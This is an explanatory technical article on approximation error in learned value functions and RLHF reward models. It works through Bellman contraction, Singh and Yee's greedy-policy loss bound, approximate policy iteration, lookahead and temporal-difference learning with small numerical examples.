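# Approximation error in learned reward and value models

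## Value functions, reward models and the errors they make

Many AI systems learn from scores produced by another trained model. A game-playing program trains a network to predict the winner from a position, then picks moves that lead to positions with high predictions. A chatbot's developer trains a network to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Companies also use one language model to grade the output of another. These scoring models are called learned evaluators, and their output stands in for the quality of behaviour, which nobody can measure on every input. An evaluator's approximation error is the gap between its output and the quantity it stands in for. Researchers study how large that gap is and how much worse a system behaves when it follows scores that are slightly or badly wrong.

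Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

### A world with three states

A state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. In each state the system takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to another state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The following invented world has three states:

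| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.3 | A |
| A | go | 0 | B |
| B | back | 0.5 | A |
| B | go | 0 | C |
| C | stay | 1 | C |

Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a system that stays in C forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the value of C. A value function gives such a total for every state, either under a stated policy or under the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

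Consider a cautious policy that stays in A and goes back from B. Staying in A is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. From B the system receives 0.5 and lands in A, so B is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. This second calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over next states where chance decides. For the best policy the equation takes the maximum over actions:

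V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × average of V*(s′) ]

Here, s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. In the example, the solution is 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, and the best policy always moves toward C.

The right-hand side also defines a mapping, called the Bellman operator, that turns any estimate of the values into a new estimate. An initial estimate of zero for every state has errors of 8.1, 9 and 10. Applying the operator once gives estimates of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, with errors of 7.8, 8.5 and 9. Applying it again gives estimates of 0.57, 0.9 and 1.9. The worst-case error, meaning the largest error over all states, fell from 10 to 9 to 8.1, so each application multiplied it by 0.9.

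This holds in general. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) give a short proof for a fixed policy in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. If we apply the operator to two different estimates and subtract the results, the rewards cancel, leaving in each state γ times an average of the differences in the next states. An average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, so the largest difference shrinks by at least the factor γ. The same bound holds for the version with a maximum over actions, because two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between their entries. Mathematicians call such a mapping a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, which here is the true value function.

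Repeated application, or value iteration, therefore leaves a worst-case error of at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) after k rounds, provided that the first estimate lies in the possible range. Reducing this bound to 0.05 takes about 50 rounds for γ = 0.9 and about 760 for γ = 0.99. Problems with discount factors close to 1 are generally harder, and most of the error bounds in this subject include 1/(1 − γ), which grows as γ approaches 1.

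Contraction also lets us bound an estimate's error without knowing the true values. The Bellman residual is the gap between an estimate and the result of looking one step ahead with it. The worst-case error is at most the largest residual divided by 1 − γ. For the all-zero estimate, the largest residual is 1, at C, so the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is exactly the error at C.

### Exact policy iteration

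A second classical method, policy iteration, alternates two steps. Evaluation computes the current policy's value function by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Greedy improvement then uses a one-step lookahead to select the highest-scoring action in each state.

The cautious policy has values of 3, 3.2 and 10 in A, B and C. In B, going on to C scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 against 3.2 for going back, so the policy switches. In A, going to B scores only 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88 against 3 for staying, so the policy stays. The second evaluation gives 3, 9 and 10. Going from A to B now scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the policy switches there too. This switch comes a round later because the effect of the reward in C moves back only one state per round. A third evaluation gives 8.1, 9 and 10, no action scores higher than the current one, and the procedure stops at the best policy.

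A lemma in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the worst-case error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round under both value iteration and policy iteration. For policy iteration, this guarantee assumes that each policy is evaluated exactly. Approximate policy iteration uses a learned estimate instead and can lose part of the guarantee.

### Why nobody can list the states

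Exact evaluation needs one number per state. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ possible arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² according to MathWorld. Only about 1.2 per cent of these are legal, which is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The problem is far worse for text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. There are therefore about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-token responses with the smallest of these vocabularies and about 10⁵⁴¹⁸ with the largest. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even with two sensible choices at each token, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, sensible responses.

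The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training recipe later chatbots followed, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model, with 4 to 9 responses to each, or at most about 300,000 responses. Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. An evaluator trained on samples of this size has to extrapolate to all other prompts and responses.

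### How evaluators learn

The simplest approximator is linear. The designer picks features, a fixed list of numbers that describe a state, and the approximator multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. In the three-state world, the features could be the constant 1 and the position (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C), so two weights would replace three table entries. The reduction is small here but would be enormous with 10¹⁷⁰ states.

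A neural network learns its own features. It passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the average error on the data. This makes it far more flexible than a model with fixed features, but much harder to prove anything about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists, as a practical pitfall, assuming that convergence in the tabular case carries over to neural networks.

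**Reward models.** Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response i a score rᵢ and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

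A lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points means 95 per cent. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. Training minimises the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the data. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by 1 point. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most commonly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

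Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore at best reveal the true reward up to an additive constant, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes explicit. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The error of a reward model has no definite size until someone fixes these constants. The formula also gives each response a single score, and no set of scores can fit the choices of raters who prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

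**Critics.** The critic is a value network trained alongside a policy during reinforcement learning. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The critic is usually another copy of the language model with a layer that outputs a number, and at every token it predicts how much reward is still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and a target. The target can be the total reward the policy went on to collect, or it can be r + γV(s′), the next reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the second form. Training the critic on its own later estimates is called bootstrapping.

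Language-model training often departs from the textbook setting in two ways. First, developers usually set γ = 1, so the Bellman operator need not shrink errors at each step, and values stay finite only because every response ends. Second, some popular algorithms have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. This avoids errors from a learned critic but not errors in the scores.

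A **judge** is a language model that receives written instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict in words. It often needs no further training, though some developers train models specifically to judge. The widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the two answers, but testing is needed to establish whether a judge does so.

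### Three sources of error

A learned reward or value model can be wrong because none of the functions it can represent is close to the correct one, because it had too little training data, or because training stopped before reaching the best fit to the data.

The first of these is misspecification, which remains however much data one collects. The linear approximator with a constant and a position as features can only represent values that lie on a straight line. The best policy's values, 8.1, 9 and 10, nearly do, and the closest line misses them by at most 0.025. The cautious policy's values are 3, 3.2 and 10, and the closest line misses them by as much as 1.65. The same features can therefore suit one policy and fail another, which matters for any method that evaluates a series of policies.

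*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) combines the three in one inequality:

excess loss ≤ misspecification + optimisation error + 2 × statistical error

Excess loss is how much worse the trained network does, on average over the whole distribution, than the best conceivable predictor. Statistical error is the largest gap, over all networks in the class, between loss on the sample and loss on the whole distribution. It counts twice because the sample can understate the loss of the network that training found and overstate the loss of a better one that training passed over. A larger network lowers misspecification but can raise statistical error by fitting quirks of the sample. More data reduces only statistical error.

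All three terms measure distance from the target in the data. If raters favor a confident tone over accuracy, a reward model could bring every term to zero and still have the same bias.

### Average error and worst-case error

The inequality for excess loss concerns an average, as does almost everything that training minimises. The contraction argument concerns the maximum. The two can differ enormously. Suppose that a critic for the best policy in the three-state world learned from data in which C hardly ever appeared:

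| State | Share of the data | Error of the critic | Error after one Bellman step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 49.9% | 0.01 | 9 |
| C | 0.1% | 10 | 9 |
| **Average** | | **0.02** | **4.5** |
| **Maximum** | | **10** | **9** |

The critic's average error is small, at 0.02 on values near 9. Its mean squared error, the measure used in critic training, is 0.1, which is still not alarming. A test on 500 randomly drawn states would miss C about 61 per cent of the time.

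The last column shows the errors after one application of the Bellman operator for the policy that always heads for C. The maximum error falls from 10 to 9, as the theorem guarantees. The average error rises more than two-hundredfold, because B, a common state, takes its new value from C, a rare one. A small average error is therefore a poor guide by itself to the result of the next round of learning. It is useful only if the data represent the states that the policy reaches, a condition that theorists call coverage.

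### Wrong values and wrong rewards

Errors in value functions and reward models do harm in a similar way, by changing which option looks best. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favours those whose scores are too high. A small error can reverse the choice between two candidates with close scores, but adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

Unlike reward-model errors, value errors feed back into later estimates through bootstrapping. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, if the estimate for C is 2 points too high, the next update makes B 1.8 too high, and the one after that makes A 1.62 too high. In an exact table with correct rewards, the error fades because each pass multiplies it by at most 0.9. An approximator adds a new fitting error at each pass. If that error never exceeds ε in any state, the total can approach ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ), which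 is 10ε when γ = 0.9.

An error in the reward model changes the value function that policy iteration converges to. If a reward model scores staying in A at 1.0 instead of 0.3, with everything else correct, staying in A appears to be worth 10. Going back from B then appears to be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, more than the 9 for going on to C. Exact policy iteration therefore settles on the cautious policy it had earlier rejected, and a system that starts in A gets a true return of 3 instead of 8.1. Further rounds don't correct this, because the contraction now leads to the value function of the wrong reward, and correcting it would require new evidence about the true reward.

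Chatbot training can combine both problems. The critic learns to predict the reward model's scores, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, so even a critic with no error of its own passes on all of the reward model's mistakes. The critic's targets also shift whenever the policy changes, while a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons stays the same, even as the policy starts writing responses unlike any the raters saw.

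## Proven limits on the loss from acting on a wrong value function

Errors in a value function reduce reward only when they change the system's actions. If an estimate's worst-case error is at most ε, the basic theorems give a limit on the regret of a policy that relies on it. Most of them concern the greedy policy, which takes the action that scores highest in a one-step lookahead with the estimate. The theorems hold for tables, linear approximators and neural networks because they don't depend on where the errors come from.

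### One greedy step from a nearly correct estimate

Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) tightened an earlier result of Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of γ, the discount factor. If an estimate V̂ is within ε of the optimal value function V* in every state, the policy that acts greedily on V̂ loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) from any starting state. The proof works by bounding the loss in the state where the greedy policy loses most.

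1. The greedy policy chose b, so b scored at least as high as a when V̂ supplied the values of the next states.
2. Replacing V̂ with V* can raise the score of a by at most γε and lower the score of b by at most γε. The true score of b is therefore at most 2γε below the true score of a, which is V*(z).
3. That true score assumes that the best policy takes over after b. In fact the greedy policy carries on, which costs a further γ times its average loss in the next state. No state has a loss above L, so L ≤ 2γε + γL.
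4. Rearranging gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 1.98, compared with a maximum possible discounted total of 100.

The three-state world of the previous section shows that the constant cannot be improved. In A, going to B is worth 8.1, while staying once and then acting optimally is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.59, so going is better by 0.51. Suppose the estimate is too high by ε in A and too low by ε in B. The estimated advantage of going shrinks by 2 × 0.9 × ε, and at ε = 0.51/1.8 ≈ 0.283 the two actions tie. A greedy policy may then stay in A forever and earn 3 instead of 8.1, a loss of 5.1, which is exactly 2γε/(1 − γ).

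If every error is below 0.283, however, the greedy policy in this world is optimal. It is also optimal if the estimate is 5 points too high in every state, because the ranking of actions doesn't change. The loss depends on how the errors differ between the states being compared, and on how much better the best action is than the next best. The theorem uses neither, so its bound has to allow for the worst case of both.

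Singh and Yee also show that if the rewards used in the lookahead are off by up to α, the limit grows by 2α/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that for a fixed policy, this is exactly the largest factor by which a reward error can grow in the value function. For networks that score state–action pairs directly, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ). The numerator has no γ because the error affects the comparison of actions immediately instead of one step later. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove this version in a few lines.

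Without discounting, the losses add up. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) shows that one-step lookahead on a learned value can lose up to 2ε at each step, or 2Nε over N steps, provided that the estimate is accurate to within ε in the states the lookahead reaches. A thousand steps with ε = 0.01 give a limit of 20. The paper's method avoids this growth by constraining the whole trajectory, so that only the errors at its two ends count, but its bound also contains a slack term that nobody can limit in advance.

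Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss can still fail at its task. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal has a regret of only about 0.005.

### Approximate policy iteration

Learning systems rarely stop after one greedy step. They evaluate the new policy, improve on it and continue. Approximate policy iteration works as follows:

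1. Start with any policy.
2. Fit an estimate of the current policy's value function, with an error of at most ε in every state.
3. Switch to the policy that is greedy with respect to this estimate.
4. Return to step 2.

Here ε measures the distance to the current policy's values, which may be far from V*, so Singh and Yee's theorem does not apply directly. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved the standard result in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*: in the limit of many rounds, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². Scherrer and Lesner's *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves a more general theorem that includes this result.

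**Deterioration.** Taking one greedy action and then returning to the old policy is worth at least the old policy's value minus 2γε, because, as in the earlier proof, there are errors of ε on both sides of the comparison. The new policy acts greedily at every step and can lose this much each time, so it can be worse than the old policy by up to D = 2γε/(1 − γ).

Let Lₖ be the largest loss of the policy in round k. By the contraction property, taking the best single action and then following the old policy leaves a loss of at most γLₖ. The greedy action is worse than the best one by at most 2γε.

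**Combination.** After its first action, the new policy continues with itself and not with the old policy, which costs at most another γD. Hence

Lₖ₊₁ ≤ γLₖ + 2γε + γD = γLₖ + D

The last two terms of the middle expression add up to D. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a bound on the loss that approaches D/(1 − γ), which equals 2γε/(1 − γ)².

The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) makes an enormous difference. The table gives both limits for ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1:

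| γ | Highest possible total | Greedy step from an estimate of V* | Approximate policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 | 19,980 |

The limits of 198 and 19,980 are vacuous because they exceed the highest possible total reward, and no policy can lose more than that. At γ = 0.99, the theorem gives a limit below the highest possible total only if ε is below about 0.005, or 1/20,000 of the range of values.

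Approximate value iteration, which applies the Bellman operator and refits the approximator in each round, has the same limit. Fitting errors of ε per round can build up to ε/(1 − γ), as the previous section showed, and putting this into Singh and Yee's formula gives 2γε/(1 − γ)². *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant, 2023) gives a limit of (2γε + η)/(1 − γ)² for policy iteration when the improvement step also misses the best lookahead score by up to η.

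### Why the policies may never settle

Exact policy iteration stops because there are finitely many policies and each new one is at least as good as the last. When the values are approximate, a policy that appears better may not be, so the procedure can return to a policy it has already left.

The following two-state example is adapted from *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010). In state 1, the system can stay for a reward of 1 or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. State 2 always leads back to state 1, also with a reward of 0. The approximator has a single weight w and values state 1 at w and state 2 at 2w. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

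- The policy that stays visits only state 1, whose value is 10, so training sets w = 10. State 2 then appears to be worth 20, although its true value is 9. Going scores 0.9 × 20 = 18 and staying scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the greedy policy goes.
- The policy that goes never earns anything, so training sets w = 0. Staying now scores 1 and going scores 0, so the greedy policy stays.

The procedure alternates forever between the best policy and the worst. More balanced data would not help, because the approximator cannot represent two nearly equal values. If training weighted both states equally, the best fit for the policy that stays would be w = 5.6, and the estimated value of going would still be higher than that of staying, at 10.08 to 6.04.

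Bertsekas explains the general mechanism by dividing the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. In the example, staying is greedy for w below 1.11 and going is greedy above it. The procedure can settle on a policy only if the weights fitted to that policy fall in its own region, and here neither policy's do. Because there are finitely many policies and each determines the next, a procedure that cannot settle must cycle.

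Many practical methods that change the policy after only a few small weight updates can show a subtler effect called chattering. In the example, w would rise toward 10 while the system stays and fall toward 0 while it goes, so it would settle near 1.11 while the policy kept switching. A flat curve of weights or training loss is therefore not evidence that the policy has stopped changing.

If the policies converge, the limit on the loss shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The new policy is then the same as the old one, so the deterioration term γD disappears from the inequality. This leaves L ≤ γL + 2γε, and therefore L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 instead of 198 in the running example.

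Aggregation methods guarantee this convergence. They sort states into groups and solve a smaller decision problem whose states are the groups. According to Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aggregation avoids oscillation because its estimates are averages with non-negative weights, so raising the targets can never lower an estimate. Ordinary least-squares fits lack this property. Aggregation still introduces approximation error, which *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) limits to σ/(1 − γ), where σ is the largest difference in true optimal value between states in the same group. Inserting this into Singh and Yee's formula gives a loss bound of 2γσ/(1 − γ)², so the squared factor returns when the bound is expressed in terms of σ instead of the error of the estimate.

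### An example that reaches the limit

The bound is tight, even though it gives a limit of 198 on a scale of 100. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave an example in which approximate policy iteration attains it, and Scherrer and Lesner showed that the same example works for approximate value iteration.

The following version rescales the example to rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005. The states form an infinite chain, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. State 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step. In every other state, the system can move down by one for a reward of 1, or stay for a smaller reward. The reward for staying is 0.9901 in state 2 and falls toward 0.01 further up the chain. Moving down is always optimal, and every state has a value of 100.

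In round k, the estimate is 0.005 too low in state k, 0.005 too high in state k + 1 and correct everywhere else. These two errors produce an exact tie in state k + 1, so the greedy policy may stay there forever. Its loss from that state is 99 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), which is about 1 after the first round and 63 after 100 rounds. With enough rounds, errors of only 0.005 on a scale of 100 can lead to a loss of nearly 99.

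A better constant therefore requires further assumptions or a different algorithm. Murthy and colleagues add assumptions. They study average reward per step, which corresponds to γ approaching 1, where the standard bound grows without limit. They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, and that p is a lower limit on the share of time any policy spends in any state. With exact maximisation, the long-run loss per step is then at most 2ε/p. This limit goes to zero as ε does, unlike the standard bound in that setting. But the shares add up to 1, so p cannot exceed one divided by the number of states, and for a game like Go the limit would be far more vacuous than the standard bound.

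### Rotating policies and looking further ahead

In the chain example, each policy makes only one mistake, in a different state each round, and repeats it forever. Scherrer and Lesner exploit this by running the last m policies in rotation, newest first. The resulting policy is non-stationary, meaning that its action depends on the time as well as the state. In the chain, the newest policy stays in its bad state once. The next policy makes its mistake in a different state, so it moves on. With a long rotation, the total loss is therefore below 1 instead of near 99.

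Rotating through m policies reduces the limit to 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 20.7 for 10 policies and 3.1 for 100, and it approaches 1.98 for very long rotations. For value iteration, only the final output changes. The policy-iteration version must also evaluate the rotation in each round, not just the newest policy. The system has to store all m policies, and 100 copies of a large neural network would take a lot of memory. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) examines this trade-off between memory and the size of the limit, and extends the analysis to weighted averages of the error.

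The more familiar remedy is to look more than one step ahead. An H-step lookahead searches through sequences of H actions, adds up the rewards along the way and uses the learned estimate only for the states at the end. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) note in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this selects the same action as applying the Bellman operator to the estimate H − 1 times and then looking one step ahead. Each application multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ, so Singh and Yee's limit becomes 2γᴴε/(1 − γ).

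Policy iteration gains more. Each round now multiplies the old loss by γᴴ instead of γ, and Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting limit as 2γᴴε/((1 − γ)(1 − γᴴ)). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01:

| H | γᴴ | Limit from an estimate of V* | Limit for policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.98 | 198 |
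| 5 | 0.951 | 1.90 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 1.81 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 1.21 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.73 | 1.2 |

Using ten steps barely reduces γᴴ but cuts the limit for policy iteration by a factor of ten. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the term 1 − γᴴ, because losses from earlier rounds now shrink faster with each round.

The computation needed for exact search generally grows exponentially with depth. With only two actions per state, there are 1,024 sequences of 10 actions and about 10¹⁵ of 50. Practical systems therefore sample the tree, which makes the lookahead inexact. If this adds an error of η to the comparison of actions, the limit rises by η/((1 − γ)(1 − γᴴ)), which has no factor of γᴴ to shrink it. For H = 10 and η = 0.01, this adds about 10.5 to the 18.9 in the table.

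Efroni and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of combining search with learning. Many programs choose actions with a deep search but then update the value function by following the new policy for only m steps and using the old estimate for the rest. Even if every calculation is exact, this can multiply the worst-case error by γᵐ + γᴴ, which is 1.9 for γ = 0.99 and m = H = 5, and a four-state example attains that factor. Reusing the improved values that the search has already computed for the states just below the root fixes the problem, because each round then multiplies the worst-case error by γᴴ, which is less than 1.

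All the limits for policy iteration also assume that the error in each evaluation is at most ε. Winnicki and colleagues give a two-state example with linear features in which the estimates grow without bound when the lookahead and the evaluation are both too short, so no fixed ε can bound the error.

### Why practice is often better

Bertsekas, who helped prove the standard bound, calls it conservative in practice. He reports in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a few rounds often achieve most of the eventual improvement. In the chain example, neighbouring states must have errors of opposite sign, and these errors must move up one state each round and always create a tie. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary fitting errors to follow this pattern.

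*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Newton's method to explain the loss from acting greedily on an estimated value function. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the resulting linear equation. The Bellman equation for V* is curved because it contains a maximum over actions. Fixing the greedy actions turns it into a linear equation that touches the original at the current estimate, and the solution of this linear equation is the greedy policy's true value function. Going from an estimate to the value of its greedy policy is therefore a Newton step. Close to the solution, Newton's method reduces errors more than proportionally, so a moderately wrong estimate can lead to a policy with negligible loss. In the three-state world, any estimate within 0.283 of the truth gives no loss.

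For problems with finitely many states and actions, Bertsekas adds that a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however wrong the estimate is. In the three-state world, an estimate that is off by up to 10 needs at most 35 steps of lookahead, since 34 applications of the Bellman operator reduce the error to at most 0.278. But this calculation uses the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which comes from V*, so someone who has only the learned estimate cannot tell whether it is already close enough to guarantee an optimal policy.

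Bertsekas is less optimistic in his other writings. In *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods*, he calls the standard bound "far from reassuring" because γ is usually close to 1 and the worst-case error may be large. He suspects that oscillation explains the poor Tetris scores of some policy-iteration methods. In his survey *Approximate Policy Iteration* (2010), he also questions whether a more accurate value function yields a better policy. The three-state world supports his doubt: an estimate that is 5 points too high everywhere leads to the best policy, while one that is 0.3 too high in A and 0.3 too low in B leads to a policy that loses 5.1.

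### A check that does not need the true values

Every limit so far depends on ε, which nobody can compute without the true values. The residual bound from the previous section, which Singh and Yee credit to a 1971 paper by Evan Porteus, avoids this problem by using δ, the largest Bellman residual over all states. The distance from V̂ to V* is at most δ/(1 − γ). By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the distance from V̂ to its one-step update, which is δ, plus the distance from that update to V*. Because the update is a contraction, the second part is at most γ times the distance from V̂ to V*. Rearranging gives the bound.

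Inserting δ/(1 − γ) into Singh and Yee's formula limits the greedy policy's loss to 2γδ/(1 − γ)², which is 198 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. A more direct argument lowers the limit to 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the same example. The greedy policy's own Bellman operator updates V̂ exactly as the operator with the maximum does, so V̂ is within δ/(1 − γ) of the greedy policy's true values as well as the best policy's. The two policies' values therefore differ by at most twice that distance. Measuring δ after training could replace the vacuous limit for policy iteration with a useful one, however the estimate arose. Both formulas divide by zero when γ = 1, so neither gives a limit in that case.

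The difficulty is that δ is a maximum over all states. Suppose that a critic in the three-state world has learned the values 3 for A, 3.2 for B and 0 for C:

| State | Estimate | One-step update | Residual | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The greedy policy stays in A and returns to A from B, so a system that starts in either state never reaches C. Every state it visits has a residual of zero, and more experience would not change that. Yet it earns 3 from A instead of 8.1. The formula is still correct, because with δ = 1 it allows an error of 10, which is the actual error at C, but nobody can know that δ is 1 without checking C.

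Random checks can also miss a large residual. If only one of the 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions had one, a test of 10¹⁸ random positions would find it with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵³. Ruling out such a position requires either checking every state or knowing something about how the residual varies between states. That knowledge can come from the structure of problems that split into small, loosely connected parts. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues used this structure in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2003) to bound the residual without checking every state, in a study with problems of more than 10⁴⁰ states.

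## Linear features: guarantees, divergence and computable bounds

The bounds in the previous section take the estimate's error as given. For linear approximators, researchers have also proved how large the error can be after training. The answer depends heavily on which states the training data contain.

### Projection onto the features

With k features, φ₁(s) to φₖ(s), a linear approximator estimates the value of state s as

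V̂(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

With N states, a value function is a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space. The estimates the weights can produce form a flat k-dimensional subset of this space, like a line or plane through the origin. The true value function usually lies outside this subset. Projecting a function onto the features means finding the point in the subset nearest to it.

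Least-squares training measures distance by the mean squared error, so each state counts in proportion to its share of the data. The theorem below instead weights each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. Here, "average error" means the square root of the mean squared error under those long-run weights.

In one example, a policy alternates between two states, with γ = 0.99. Leaving state 1 earns a reward of 1 and leaving state 2 earns nothing, so the true values are 50.3 and 49.7. A single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimates are w and 2w. Projecting the true values onto this feature gives w ≈ 30, so the estimates are 30 and 60, with a root-mean-square error of 16.

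### Temporal-difference learning

Nobody can compute this projection without the true values. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses bootstrapping instead. After each transition from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error of a one-step prediction and adjusts every weight:

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

wⱼ ← wⱼ + α δ φⱼ(s)

Here, α is a small step size. The update treats r + γV̂(s′) as a fixed target, although the target depends on the weights being updated.

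*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that this procedure converges if the data come from one endless run of the policy. The proof assumes that the run keeps returning to every state, that no feature is a combination of the others, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The average error of the final estimate is then at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest average error that any weights can achieve. The theorem originally had the constant 1/(1 − γ), and a footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the improvement. For γ = 0.99, the original constant is 100 and the improved one is about 7.1.

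The proof combines two facts about the average error.

1. **Looking ahead contracts.** Draw a state according to the policy's long-run shares and let the policy take one step. The next state has the same distribution. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, averaging over next states cannot increase the mean squared error. Discounting then multiplies the average error by γ.
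2. **Projection does not expand.** By Pythagoras' theorem, the projections of two functions are never further apart than the functions themselves.
3. Looking ahead and then projecting is therefore a contraction with exactly one fixed point. On average, the TD updates move the weights toward it.
4. Let e be the average error at the fixed point and b the smallest achievable one. The fixed point and the projection of the true values both result from looking ahead and projecting, starting from functions that are e apart. They are therefore at most γe apart. This gap is at right angles to the error of the projection, so e² ≤ b² + γ²e², which gives e ≤ b/√(1 − γ²).

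Using the triangle inequality in the last step gives e ≤ b + γe and hence the original constant.

The first fact does not always hold for other distributions. It failed in the three-state world, where the critic's data almost never included C, the state in which the policy spends nearly all its time.

In the two-state example, TD learning converges to w = 0.96, which gives estimates of 0.96 and 1.92 for states that are worth about 50. The average error is 48.6, three times the best achievable and well within the bound. If w started at 30, the estimate for state 2 would be 60, but its TD target would be only 0.99 × 30 = 29.7. State 2 would then push w down about twice as strongly as state 1 would push it up, so w would fall.

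A variant called TD(λ) uses longer runs of actual rewards before it relies on an estimate. The parameter λ ranges from 0, which gives the method above, to 1, which uses no estimates. With γ = 0.99, the factor in the improved bound falls from 7.1 at λ = 0 to 2.4 at λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1. But longer runs are noisier, so Bertsekas describes the choice of λ as a trade-off between a better approximation and the number of samples needed.

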